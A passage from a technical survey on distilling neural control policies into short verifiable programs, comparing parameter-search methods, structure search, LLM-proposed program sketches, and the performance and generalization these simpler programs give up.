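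The procedure uses only the scores. It needs no derivative of the simulator, which may contain collisions or clipped commands, or of the network, which is only queried. Each trial program controls the system in its own rollouts, so the scores also account for the effect of θ on the states. The optimization literature calls data that change with the parameters in this way *decision-dependent*, and *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) applies the same Gaussian smoothing to such problems. One of its methods tests a single point per update and subtracts a constant from the score. The noise is lowest when the constant is close to the current score. Zhu and colleagues' two-sided difference has a similar effect, because anything common to the two scores cancels.

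Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, call this algorithm basic random search and note that different communities have rediscovered it over at least fifty years. Their version averages N directions per update and maximizes reward, while Zhu and colleagues use one direction and maximize closeness to the oracle.

### Why it suits short programs

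Random search slows down as the number of parameters d grows. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) cites a general result that searches without gradients take longer by a factor proportional to d. A simple case shows why. If the score falls off equally steeply in every direction and has no noise, the best fixed step size multiplies the expected squared distance from the optimum by

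1 − 1/(d + 2)

at each update. To come ten times closer, the search needs about 16 updates for the pendulum's two gains, 94 for an affine formula with 19 parameters, and 226,000 for a network with 49,000. Real objectives are noisier and more lopsided, so these figures are useful only for comparison.

The usual alternative in reinforcement learning is to add noise to the actions rather than the parameters. In an example from *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), action noise requires searching 6,000 dimensions, because every time step adds more dimensions, while parameter noise requires searching 17. The advantage of parameter noise is even greater for long rollouts of a short program.

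### Settings for ν, the step size and the rollouts

Zhu and colleagues don't give their values for ν, α or the number of rollouts, so anyone who reimplements the search has to tune them.

A small ν makes the estimate noisy. The two scores come from different random rollouts, and dividing their difference by ν magnifies the part due to chance. Halving ν doubles this noise, and offsetting the increase takes four times as many rollouts. Starting both trial programs from the same initial states, with the same disturbances, removes much of the noise without extra rollouts. With a large ν, the smoothed objective averages over programs that behave quite differently. On the machine s′ = 1.2s + a, a gain between −2.2 and −0.2 is stable. With ν = 1, many trial gains fall outside this range, and their errors grow so quickly that they dominate the average. The search then settles near the middle of the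 range regardless of what the oracle does. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) cites a proof that, for sufficiently regular objectives, the method converges to a point of zero slope as the smoothing shrinks to nothing. A sensible schedule therefore starts with a larger ν and reduces it.

If α is too large, θ overshoots and the score jumps around. Even a good α can become too large later in the search. When Mania and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, the spread of the rewards grew, because a small change to a good gait could make the humanoid fall early. Without correction, the steps at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start, so they divided each step by the standard deviation of the rewards collected for it. The same correction should help with the unsafe-state penalty, which can cause similar jumps because one trial program that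 enters an unsafe state changes the score by thousands.

They also subtracted a running mean from each state variable and divided by its standard deviation. Without this normalization, they could not train a linear policy for the humanoid. Normalization was impractical on an unstable linear system, where a bad controller lets the state grow exponentially and ruins the running statistics. For a pendulum, it is safer to use fixed scales from the oracle's rollouts. Either way, the engineer should convert the gains back to the original units afterwards, which turns the subtracted means into a constant in the formula.

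With both corrections, Mania and colleagues tuned α to between 0.01 and 0.03 and ν to between 0.0075 and 0.03 for six simulated robots. The number of directions per update ranged from 1 for a swimming robot to 230 for the humanoid. These are reasonable first guesses for a linear program with scaled inputs, though an imitation score may need different ones.

The random seed can matter as much as any of these settings. Over 100 seeds, about 70% of runs succeeded on each robot except a two-legged walker, where 20% did. Some humanoid runs ended in odd gaits, such as hopping on one leg or walking backwards. This should be less of a problem with an imitation objective, because the oracle has only one gait, but penalties and clipped actions can still create local optima. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs have an 89% chance of at least one success.

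When stored data exist, the least-squares solution is a better starting point than θ = 0. Random search can then correct it for the states that the program itself visits.

### Bayesian optimization

*Bayesian optimization*, which Verma and colleagues used for all their racing programs, fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, whereas random search uses each score for only one update. For any untried θ, the model predicts the imitation error and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. The next θ is typically the one that maximizes the expected improvement over the lowest error found so far.

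Suppose the best error so far is 10. One candidate has a predicted error of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a predicted error of 12 with a standard deviation of 4. The expected improvement is 0.04 for the first and 0.79 for the second, so the method tries the second even though its error is probably higher. The new score reduces the uncertainty around that point, and the method then picks the next candidate in the same way.

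Bayesian optimization makes sense when each score is slow to compute, because it can find good values in tens or hundreds of trials. Fitting the usual model, a Gaussian process, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of trials, and the model becomes unreliable beyond roughly twenty parameters. It is also based on the assumption that nearby values of θ have similar scores.

On stored racing data, the scores take little compute, and once the guards are fixed, a linear program finds the best PID formula for one action exactly. An engineer could therefore use Bayesian optimization only to search for the guard thresholds, and solve for each branch's gains exactly at every trial. For a two-branch program like the one for Aalborg, this would reduce the number of unknowns in the Bayesian search from about six to one.

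### The MaxSAT encoding

Verma and colleagues use a second method when the actions come from a short list. For each recorded history, they write a constraint requiring the program's output to match the oracle's to within a fixed error. The oracle's output is a known number, but the program's output depends on θ. They use symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of numbers, to turn each constraint into a condition on θ.

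Their Acrobot program has the form "if θ + h₄ < 0 then 2 else 0", where h₄ is a sensor reading. Four recorded states might give these conditions:

| h₄ | Oracle's action | Condition on θ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 2 | θ < 0.20 |
| −0.10 | 0 | θ ≥ 0.10 |
| 0.00 | 0 | θ ≥ 0 |
| 0.05 | 2 | θ < −0.05 |

No θ satisfies all four constraints. Verma and colleagues accept an imperfect match because the oracle only approximates the best policy. They give each constraint a weight and use a *MaxSAT* solver to look for the θ that satisfies the greatest total weight. With equal weights, any θ from 0.10 up to 0.20 is optimal, satisfying three of the four constraints. The program they found uses 0.1357. The weights could also reflect how much reward a wrong action would lose, as VIPER's do, so that the solver gives up the least important constraints first.

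They compared the two methods on Acrobot and two other standard control games. In CartPole the controller has to balance a pole on a cart, and in MountainCar it has to rock an underpowered car up a hill. Higher returns are better in all three.

| Controller | Acrobot | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | −63.17 | 197.53 | −84.73 |
| Program, SMT-based search | −84.16 | 183.15 | −108.06 |
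| Program, Bayesian optimization | −127.21 | 143.21 | −143.86 |
| Return that counts as solving the game | none set | 195 | −110 |

The distillation gap with the SMT-based search was between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap with Bayesian optimization. Only the SMT-based program for MountainCar performed well enough to count as a solution.

Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of legal actions, at most three. The solver could work from a small set of histories, while Bayesian optimization needed a larger set and had more trouble avoiding local minima. The example above makes this plausible. Changing θ from 0.12 to 0.13 doesn't change the program's action in any recorded state, so the error is flat between jumps and gives a smooth model little information. The solver handles the jumps directly. The table has one figure per method and game, with no spread across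 runs, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

The SMT-based method did not scale well to continuous actions, and Verma and colleagues dropped it for racing. They don't analyze why, but the form of the constraints may explain it. When each branch returns a constant, a history only restricts the guard. When each branch contains a PID formula, either the guard must hold and the first formula must come close enough to the neural policy's action, or the guard must fail and the second formula must. The solver may have to consider both cases for every history in a lap. The engineer must also choose the tolerance. A tight tolerance rejects nearly every state when the sketch is weak, and a loose one accepts bad programs.

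### Which method to use

| Method | Suitable sketches | Cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Formulas linear in θ, on stored states | One matrix solution | Gains change greatly with new data; good fit but early crash |
| Sparse regression | Polynomials with many candidate terms | A few matrix solutions per threshold | Different terms survive on different samples; the closed loop becomes unstable after deletions |
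| Random search | Up to a few hundred real parameters, scored on fresh rollouts | Two batches of rollouts per direction, for many updates | Score jumps or stalls; seeds end at different scores |
| Bayesian optimization | Up to about twenty parameters, including guard thresholds | Tens to hundreds of scores, plus the model | Long runs without improvement, especially with discrete actions |
| MaxSAT | Guards with a short list of actions | Can grow exponentially with the number of histories | Solver runs out of time; much of the weight remains unsatisfied |

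None of these methods selects the program's structure, but gradient training can adjust structure and parameters together if the sketch is differentiable (see the next section).

Zhu and colleagues report synthesis times of 41 to 1,217 seconds for their fifteen benchmarks. These times don't include training the network, but they appear to include the proofs and any repeated fits, because the loop alternates between fitting and proving. If so, the parameter search alone took less than 1,217 seconds (about twenty minutes) even in the slowest case.

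### Is the oracle necessary?

Random search works on any score, so an engineer with a fixed sketch could skip the network and search for the θ with the highest return. Zhu and colleagues tried direct training on the pendulum with the torque limited to ±1, and it failed, although imitation succeeded. This may be because the network had already learned to work within the limit. The program could then copy the small torques in the network's recorded actions, which is close to a regression and easier than solving the constrained problem directly.

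The racing experiments give some independent evidence that imitating an oracle helps the search. Verma and colleagues also ran their synthesizer with the sketch but without an oracle. On the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the program it found took 2 minutes 7 seconds per lap, compared with just under 1 minute 2 seconds for the program that imitated the network, and earned about half the reward per step. On Aalborg, twelve hours of searching without an oracle produced no program that could finish the race. The advantage of imitation may come partly from faster scoring, since a search that optimizes the return has to drive each candidate around the track, while an imitation search can score many candidates on the same stored lap.

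Mania and colleagues' results are strong evidence against any general claim that simple controllers can't be trained directly. Without an oracle, their search found linear policies with high rewards for all six robots. The average reward for the humanoid was above 11,500, the highest reported for that task at the time. Reaching a reward of 6,000 took substantial computation, with a median of 21 minutes on 48 processors. In the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, they warn that the usual assessments of performance on these benchmarks are optimistic. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* presents Marvel, which also trains programs directly. It verifies the closed loop during training and adjusts the parameters to reduce the worst-case safety violation.

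The pendulum failure is therefore weak evidence about other machines, or even about other attempts on the same one. If direct training succeeded on one seed in five, as it did for the two-legged walker, five attempts would all fail about a third of the time. Small details of the reward can also decide the outcome. The standard rewards for several of the robots include a bonus for every step without a fall, and with this bonus the search found policies that stood still, so Mania and colleagues had to subtract it during training. A fair test would run the same random search on both scores, with the same number of rollouts and many seeds, and would count the network's training as part of the imitation method.

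If a good network has already been trained, imitation is the obvious first choice. If a network would be trained only to teach a linear formula, it makes sense to try direct search first. If the machine is nearly linear, both methods may be poor choices. On a small unstable linear system, Mania and colleagues found that estimating the equations of motion and computing the controller from them needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than random search.

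## Finding the branches and the program's structure

Guards are harder to fit than gains. A small change in a gain alters every action slightly, but a small change in a guard's threshold replaces a few actions and leaves the rest unchanged. On stored states, the error therefore stays flat between jumps as the threshold moves, as with the Acrobot threshold, so its slope doesn't show which way to adjust the threshold. On fresh rollouts, moving the threshold can also make the program take the other branch at one step, which changes every later state.

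The best position for one threshold also depends on the others. To reproduce the clipped oracle (−5x limited to between −1 and 1), a program needs guards at −0.2 and 0.2. With only one guard and an affine formula on each side, the best position for the guard is 0, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.18. Placing it at −0.2, a correct boundary, gives 0.28. A search that adds one guard at a time and never moves it would keep the guard at 0 and end up with three guards instead of two.

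One guard on one sensor is still easy to find. The engineer can sort 1,000 recorded states by that sensor's reading, try the 999 thresholds between neighbors, and fit each side by least squares. But a guard that combines both pendulum variables can divide 1,000 states in about 500,000 ways, and one that combines four variables can do so in about 41 billion. The possible arrangements of branches multiply these numbers. Five conditionals can nest in 42 ways, and if each of the six resulting branches holds a PID formula for one of 29 sensors, there are about 25 billion combinations before counting the guards.

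*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* illustrates this growth with a toy grammar in which an expression is either x or f applied to two smaller expressions. The grammar has 26 expressions of depth up to 4, 677 of depth up to 5 and 458,330 of depth up to 6. Forbidding f as the second argument of f cuts the last number to six. The paper's search uses dozens of such forbidden forms, called *antipatterns*. One excludes "if not b then A else B", because "if b then B else A" does the same thing.

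Imitation on stored states allows another standard shortcut, *observational equivalence*, because its inputs are fixed. The search keeps only one of any group of expressions that agree on all the given inputs. If two guards divide the stored states identically, it needs to try only one of them until new rollouts add a state on which they differ. A search that scores programs by their return can't use this shortcut because its inputs are simulator states, which depend on the program.

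### Neurally Directed Program Search

Verma and colleagues limit the number of candidates by considering only programs that resemble the current one. For the racing car, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Drive one lap with the oracle, and record the sensor readings and actions.
2. Enumerate templates that the sketch permits, fit each one to the oracle's actions, and keep a pool of close imitators. Race them, and start from the one with the highest return.
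3. Extend the record by input augmentation, with one lap driven by the current program.
4. Generate nearby templates. Replace the program's numbers with unknown parameters, delete some subexpressions, and regrow them by the rules of the sketch, trying shorter expressions first.
5. Fit each template's parameters, by Bayesian optimization in the racing experiments, and pick the program closest to the oracle on the whole record.
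6. Race this program. If the return has improved, go back to step 3. Otherwise, stop and output the previous program.

Step 4 lets all the numbers change, so an old threshold can move when the program gains a new branch. This avoids the trap in the clipped-oracle example if the parameter search finds the better position.

In each round, the algorithm picks the program closest to the oracle, but it uses the return to choose the starting program and to determine when to stop. Verma and colleagues found that the outcome was quite sensitive to the starting program, which is a good reason to race the whole initial pool. They also note that different starting positions can change the lap time by up to a second. This noise makes the stopping rule strict, because the search ends after a single round without improvement. A reimplementation could average several laps and allow a few unsuccessful rounds.

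The researchers removed one component at a time to measure what each contributes, and gave each search twelve hours. They allowed up to five nested conditionals, and if two programs had lap times within a second of each other, they chose the one with fewer conditionals.

| Version | CG-Speedway-1, lap time | Reward per step | Aalborg, lap time | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
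| No branches | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| No oracle | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | Timed out | – |
| No sketch | Timed out | – | Timed out | – |
| No input augmentation | Timed out | – | Timed out | – |

The sketch and the program's own states were necessary, but branches made little difference. On CG-Speedway-1 they saved 0.04 seconds, a much smaller difference than the starting position made. Under the paper's rule for near-ties, the program without branches would have been the better choice. On Aalborg, branches saved about six seconds, or just under 4%.

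Even those six seconds may not come from branching. In the Aalborg acceleration program, the two formulas differ only in their target, and the first applies only within 0.001 of the center line. If the scale runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, this strip is one centimeter wide on a ten-meter track. Unless the car holds the center line very precisely on the straights, it uses the second formula for almost the whole lap, as a program without branches could. The full algorithm may instead have found better gains. Deleting the guard and racing again would be an easy test.

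### Branches from failed proofs

Zhu and colleagues, whose guards are the invariants from the safety proof, add a branch only when some initial state lies outside all the invariants found so far. The two formulas for the Duffing oscillator came about in this way. Each has an invariant defined by a fourth-degree polynomial, E₁ or E₂, that must be at most zero. At the initial state (2.249, 2), E₁ is about 1,129 and E₂ is about −164, so only the second proof covers this state. Together, the two invariants cover all the initial states (x between −2.5 and 2.5, y between −2 and 2), which gives this program:

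```
def P(x, y):
    if E₁(x, y) ≤ 0: return 0.39x − 1.41y
    else if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0: return 0.88x − 2.34y
    else: abort
```

Eleven of the fifteen benchmarks needed only one formula. The quadcopter needed two, the pendulum three, and the cart-pole and four-car platoon four each. The guards mark where the proof covers each formula, and they aren't evidence that the network changes its behavior there. With a stronger invariant template, the same network might need fewer branches.

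### Making the structure differentiable

Gradients can guide the search for a structure if the search starts with a weighted mixture of all the candidates. Qiu and Zhu developed such a method in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (2022). *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) analyzes its main weakness and proposes a remedy.

In the language that both methods use, a program is either an action or "if B then A else E", where A is an action, E is another program, and B tests whether a linear function φ(s) is positive. Every program is therefore a flat list of cases. Qiu and Zhu's method replaces two kinds of hard choice with soft ones. Wherever the list could end or continue, trainable probabilities determine how much weight each option gets, and these don't depend on the state. Each guard φ(s) > 0 becomes a weight σ(φ(s)) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ(s))) on its first branch, with the rest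 on the other. The probability of action a in state s is then

π(a | s) = Σ P(ζ) · g(ζ, s) · π_ζ(a | s)

where the sum runs over the paths ζ through the mixture. P(ζ) is the probability of the structural choices along the path, g(ζ, s) is the product of its guard weights, and π_ζ is the distribution of actions at its end. Every factor has a derivative, so the training can adjust the structure, guards and actions together to increase the return.

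To turn the mixture into a single program at the end, the method keeps the most probable structure, replaces the soft guards with hard ones, and trains the remaining parameters further. If the mixture gives 55% of its probability to a program with a single action, 25% to one with four cases, and 20% to one with five, the conversion would keep the single action and delete all the guards.

Hardening a guard can also make a program follow the oracle less closely. For example, suppose a program returns 1 if −10x > 0 and −1 otherwise. With a soft guard, its average action is tanh(−5x), which roughly follows the clipped oracle. Hardening the guard leaves only the full-strength actions 1 and −1, so at x = 0.02 the action changes from about −0.1 to −1.

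Hu and colleagues analyze the loss from deleted structures. If m is the total probability of the deleted paths, the conversion changes the return by

(1/(1 − γ)) · E[ m · (Q_keep(s) − Q_del(s)) ]

where γ is the discount factor, Q_keep and Q_del are the average values of the kept and deleted paths, and the expectation is over the states that the converted program visits. The loss is large when the conversion deletes a lot of probability from paths that were better than the ones it keeps.

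DiPRL aims to make m small before the conversion. During training, it penalizes the entropy of the structure,

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

where p_d is the probability that the program ends at depth d. H is zero when one length has all the probability. Hu and colleagues prove that m is at most H, so at an entropy of 0.01 the conversion deletes no more than 1%. Too strong a penalty forces a choice before training has explored the useful branches, and too weak a penalty leaves the mixture spread out. No fixed strength worked reliably on every task, so DiPRL adjusts the strength automatically to keep H near a small positive target.

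The table gives average rewards over three runs. The first three result columns follow Qiu and Zhu's method through its stages.

| Task | Mixture | After conversion | After further training | DiPRL's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MountainCar | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pusher2D | −82.4 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
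| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Further training recovered the lost performance on Pusher2D, but not on the two tasks with simulated running robots, HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant CrossMaze. DiPRL's program did better than the further-trained program on all five tasks. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three runs. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, the standard deviation after further training was 916.

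The theory compares the mixture with a program whose guards are still soft, so it doesn't cover the loss in the tanh example, which can occur even at zero entropy. There are also far fewer structures to choose from than in the racing sketch. Hu and colleagues used a maximum depth of six, so the entropy measures uncertainty among at most six program lengths.

Neither method uses an oracle, but the same experiments include VIPER, which extracts decision trees from a trained network. VIPER's trees scored higher than DiPRL's programs on Acrobot (−67.8 against −79.9) and MountainCar (−97.1 against −110.8). They scored lower on DoorKey (0.55 against 0.95) and a lunar-landing task (164 against 260). On HalfCheetah Hurdle, the network averaged −780, so it was not worth imitating. An engineer with a good network could train the same soft mixture to match its actions, but would still have to convert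 the mixture at the end.

### Structures proposed by language models

In three systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model proposes the program's structure, and numerical or symbolic search fills in the unknowns. All three optimize the return rather than imitate a neural oracle, so their results don't show how well this approach would work for imitation.

In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) used a language model with seven billion parameters to write controllers in Python. A script replaces every number in a controller with an unknown parameter, and 100 iterations of an evolution strategy, a simple random search, tune these parameters to increase the return. The next prompt contains two of the best programs so far and an instruction to write a better one. The database treats programs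 that differ only in their numbers as the same program, which keeps duplicate structures out of the prompts.

They compared this design with one in which the language model also chose the numbers. Both had the same amount of time on each task, from two to ten hours.

| Task | Reward, numbers from the language model | Reward, fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
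| Two-legged runner | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1, a model of a commercial robot | 34 | 153 |

Each of the best programs has fewer than 35 lines. The one for the pendulum has two branches. When the rod is more than about 28° from upright, the program pushes in the direction the rod is already moving, which builds up energy. Closer to upright, it switches to a feedback formula with two gains.

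Some of the structures are misleading. The ball-in-cup program tests whether the absolute value of a distance exceeds −12.071, and later whether another exceeds −7.763. Absolute values are never negative, so both guards always hold and have no effect. The program for the four-legged robot adds random noise to its actions, so it isn't deterministic. Before reading a synthesized program, an engineer should record how often each guard holds during rollouts and consider deleting any whose result never changes.

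When the actions are continuous, *Code to Control* has the language model write only a list of features φ(o, t). These are short formulas of the observation o and the time step t, such as a measure of body posture or a sine wave for the rhythm of a gait. The action is Wφ(o, t), clipped to the motor's limits, and the random search of Mania and colleagues fits the matrix W. The system tries six feature lists per task and keeps the best result. With a neural oracle and stored states, least squares could fit W directly as long as few actions reach the limits.

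On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the controller had a return of 3,959 and covered 213 meters in 1,000 steps. A planner that used the true simulator had a return of 893. But a high return can be misleading. On Hopper, the controller had a return of 1,155 and the planner 229, yet the controller moved less than 1.5 meters. Its return was high because the task also rewards every step without a fall.

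For games with discrete actions, the language model rewrites the whole controller after each episode. In Pong, one revision aimed the paddle at the ball's predicted position instead of its current one, and the score went from −8 to +18. But 72% of the 360 Atari episodes scored below the best controller found so far in their run, so the system has to save the best one.

The Flappy Bird experiments help separate errors in a program's constants from errors in its structure. After changes to the game's physics, refitting the constants restored full survival in three of the five cases where the original controller failed. Refitting couldn't produce successful play when gravity was reversed, because that change required a different structure.

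*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses symbolic search to complete program sketches. A coding agent writes a sketch, which is a program with one hole, and sets a maximum size for the missing expression. An enumerator tries every expression of the right type up to that size, except those that match an antipattern, and scores each completed program by testing it in the game. The agent uses the scores to revise the sketch or search again.

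The study tested this method on 14 games, with 20 minutes for each. The scores are relative to those of the enumerator working alone.

| Method | Average relative score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Enumerator alone | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agent and enumerator | 1.23 | 171,000 |

The agent's sketches were worth the time they took, because the combined method scored higher with less than a tenth of the tests. It also outscored a trained neural policy in ten of the 14 games, although the network had a higher average relative score because it led by very large margins in two of the others. Each score is the worst result over several random levels, which favors the programs because the program search maximized exactly this quantity.

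Replacing the return with an imitation objective would make any of these systems search for a program that imitates the neural policy. It could also make scoring faster, because a candidate's total error never decreases as more states are scored. The search can therefore discard a candidate as soon as its running total on the stored states exceeds the lowest total of any fully scored candidate.

### Rapid switching at a guard

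A program with good formulas can still behave badly at the boundary between them. For example, suppose a machine follows s′ = s + 0.01a and a program outputs −1 if s > 0 and 1 otherwise. Starting from s = 0.005, the state moves to −0.005, then back to 0.005, and so on. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the action reverses 100 times per second. The return may barely drop, since the state stays close to zero, but the constant reversals would wear out a real motor.

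The simplest way to detect rapid switching between branches is to record which branch acts at each step of a rollout. Many switches per second, or long stretches in which each branch acts for only one or two steps, indicate the problem. The test should use the real control interval and include sensor noise, which can cause switching near a boundary even if the formulas alone don't.

With the equations of motion, an engineer can also look for trouble before running the program. Let the first formula, P₁, apply where g(s) > 0 and the second, P₂, where g(s) ≤ 0. At a point on the boundary, the rate of change of g under each formula is

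∇g(s) · f(s, P₁(s)) and ∇g(s) · f(s, P₂(s))

If the first rate is negative and the second is positive, both formulas push the state back toward the boundary, so the program keeps switching between them there. If the rates have the same sign, the state crosses the boundary and moves on.

The invariants of Zhu and colleagues prevent the program from switching repeatedly between branches. Once the state is inside the first invariant, the first formula keeps it there, so a program with k branches can switch at most k − 1 times in a run. This limit holds only while the program is in control and the model is accurate. A shield can still alternate between the program and the network.

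The narrow guard in the Aalborg program offers no such protection. Each time the car enters or leaves the central strip, the target changes by 0.04 and the acceleration command by about 0.16. Verma and colleagues proved that the command changes by at most 0.49 per step when engine speed is nearly constant. Their proof makes no assumption about the car's position, so it allows for this jump, which accounts for about a third of the limit.

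One remedy is *hysteresis*, which uses different thresholds for entering and leaving a branch. The program then has to remember which branch is active. Another is to make the formulas agree at the boundary. For affine formulas and an affine guard, this requires P₁ − P₂ to be a multiple of g, so the program can take the form

P₂(s) + c · max(0, g(s))

For a machine with two state variables, the continuous form reduces the number of parameters from nine to six, plus the sign of c. It also makes the original search easier, because moving the boundary no longer makes any action jump. The clipped oracle has this form with two guards, since it equals 1 − 5·max(0, x + 0.2) + 5·max(0, x − 0.2). The continuous form is unsuitable only when the oracle's action jumps, as it must when the actions come from a short list.

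## How much fidelity a simpler program gives up

Each extra term or guard lets a program imitate the network more closely, but it also gives a person more to read and a solver more to prove. To decide how many to include, an engineer needs to measure a program's size and how much fidelity a smaller program loses.

### Measures of simplicity

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
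| Parameters | The numbers that the search fills in | Omits numbers that the proof adds, such as the 39 in the pendulum's guards |
| Branches | The formulas that the program can choose from | One formula can have thousands of terms |
| Degree | The highest power in a formula | The number of terms also depends on the number of variables |
| Reading time | How long a person needs to work out the action in a given state | Requires test subjects and depends on their training |
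| Proof time | How long a solver needs to prove a stated property | Depends on the property and on the invariant's template |

Proof times are comparable only for the same property. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) reports a 0.49-second proof that a racing program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.63 per step when the engine speed is nearly steady. The pendulum's safety proof took 22.6 seconds, though its program is no more complicated, because the proof had to cover the rod's motion as well as the program's output.

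The counts also depend on which functions the sketch supplies ready-made. Garrido-Merchán distilled a network into nine Prolog clauses that fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Some of the clauses call a function that finds the next move with a breadth-first search around the walls. A reader who doesn't trust this function must check a path planner as well as the nine clauses.

Reading time is the most direct measure of whether people can use a program, but it is also the hardest to obtain. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler et al. (2025) replaced human readers with automatic proxies and applied them to networks and to small programs distilled from networks. Their conclusions were similar to those of user studies. No type of program had the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task, so an engineer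 can't choose one type for all machines.

### When fidelity and return disagree

A program can match the network closely and still fail. In the earlier ridge-regression example, reducing a gain from 0.25 to 0.20 left the machine stuck in place instead of returning to its target.

A program can also steer quite differently from the network and still earn nearly as much reward, as the racing programs show. In 2018, Verma and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the steering commands over a whole race. On CG-Speedway-1 it was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program. Two signals with these standard deviations must differ by at least 0.47 in root-mean-square terms, which is nearly a quarter of the range if steering runs from −1 to 1. The standard deviations come from separate races, so this is only a rough estimate of the difference on any shared set of states. The program still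 earned 97% of the network's reward per step.

Fidelity alone therefore can't show how much performance a simpler program gives up. The engineer has to run the program and measure its return.

### What the programs lost

Zhu and colleagues measured the average number of steps each machine took to settle into a steady state. They compared control by the network, shielded by the program, with control by the program alone. The table shows seven of their fifteen benchmarks.

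| Benchmark | Formulas in the program | Shielded network | Program alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 1 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 1.03 |
| Blood-sugar control | 1 | 2,464 | 2,599 | 1.05 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.33 |
| Eight-car platoon | 1 | 38.5 | 55.4 | 1.44 |
| Data-center cooling | 1 | 14.6 | 40.1 | 2.75 |
| CartPole | 4 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.81 |
| Self-driving | 1 | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.52 |

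The program was slower than the neural policy on all fifteen benchmarks, taking a median of 1.36 times as long. At 0.01 seconds per step, the difference is 3 milliseconds for the motor but almost 4 seconds for the self-driving car. The number of formulas in a program is a poor guide to its performance, because it reflects only how many the safety proof required. The eleven one-formula programs took between 1.03 and 3.52 times as long as the neural policy, and CartPole's program was not fast despite having four formulas.

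These ratios probably overstate how much is lost by using a simpler program. Zhu and colleagues fitted the programs for closeness to the neural policy and for safety, not for speed, and the search could stop at a local optimum. They also used the same affine template throughout, so there is no larger program for the same machine to compare with. A cubic formula or a different affine one might settle faster.

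In the racing experiments, the program fell further behind the network on the harder track, Aalborg. Its laps there took 45% longer than the network's 1:49.66, and it earned 23% less reward per step. On CG-Speedway-1, its laps took 13% longer than the network's 54.3 seconds.

### Smoother steering and new tracks

On Aalborg, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.90 for the network and 0.25 for the program. If the commands run from −1 to 1, the network's standard deviation was close to the maximum of 1, which would require full lock at every step, half the time in each direction.

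Standard deviation is an imperfect measure of smoothness because it ignores the order of the commands. One long left turn followed by one long right turn has the same standard deviation as a wheel that jerks from side to side at every step. The average change between consecutive commands would be a better measure. Verma and colleagues give stronger evidence of the program's smoothness by proving that one of its steering formulas changes the command by less than 0.11 per step when the car's position on the track is nearly steady.

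On four unfamiliar tracks, only the programs finished. The networks came closest to finishing on Ruudskogen, where the car crashed 42 meters short of a full lap. The program averaged 3 minutes 20 seconds per lap there.

The 2019 experiments tested transfer more thoroughly, with 25 training runs on each of five tracks and a test on each of the other four. They used programs and decision trees from PROPEL, a method described below. The programs usually finished the test track in ten of the 20 pairs of training and test tracks, the trees in five and the networks in two. The networks succeeded only on G-Track, where they were faster than the programs. Programs trained on Alpine-2, the longest track, finished on three of the other four, but those trained on G-Track or E-Road finished on only one.

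Simplicity may be only part of the reason for this advantage. The programs read few sensors, and limited inputs also helped networks generalize in the Karel experiments of Rajabpour and colleagues. The programs also drove more slowly, which leaves more room for error in an unfamiliar bend. A fairer test would give the network the same sensors and top speed.

Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door rules show how much a program's inputs can matter. The nine clauses, distilled on an 8×8 grid, used directions relative to the key, the door and the goal. They had average returns of 0.947 on 6×6 grids and 0.988 on 16×16 grids. Decision trees that tested absolute cell coordinates were also readable and did as well on 8×8 grids, but they scored zero on every other size.

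### Rules that outscored their teacher

On the two-room puzzle where Garrido-Merchán tested the advantage-gap bound, the final rules scored higher than the original network in all fifteen training runs, by an average of 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.104). After the rules were distilled from the network, a second stage tried adding, reordering and deleting clauses, and kept a change only if it raised the return by a set margin.

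Several conditions made this possible. The network's training had stopped early, so it had room for improvement. It also sampled its actions, while the rules were deterministic. The puzzle is small and has a known model, so the second stage could calculate each return exactly and never accepted a change because of a lucky rollout. Because fidelity played no part in this stage, the gain is evidence for editing a program after imitation rather than for imitation itself.

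The same approach did poorly on continuous control. On CartPole, the rules scored below decision trees from VIPER and from a standard tree learner, and they did not win in any of fifteen runs. Each condition in these rules compares one variable with a threshold, so the rules can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. With B thresholds per variable, the share of states where the rules disagree with the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B. Garrido-Merchán proves that the number of rules needed for a slanted boundary grows at least in proportion to

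B^(d−1)

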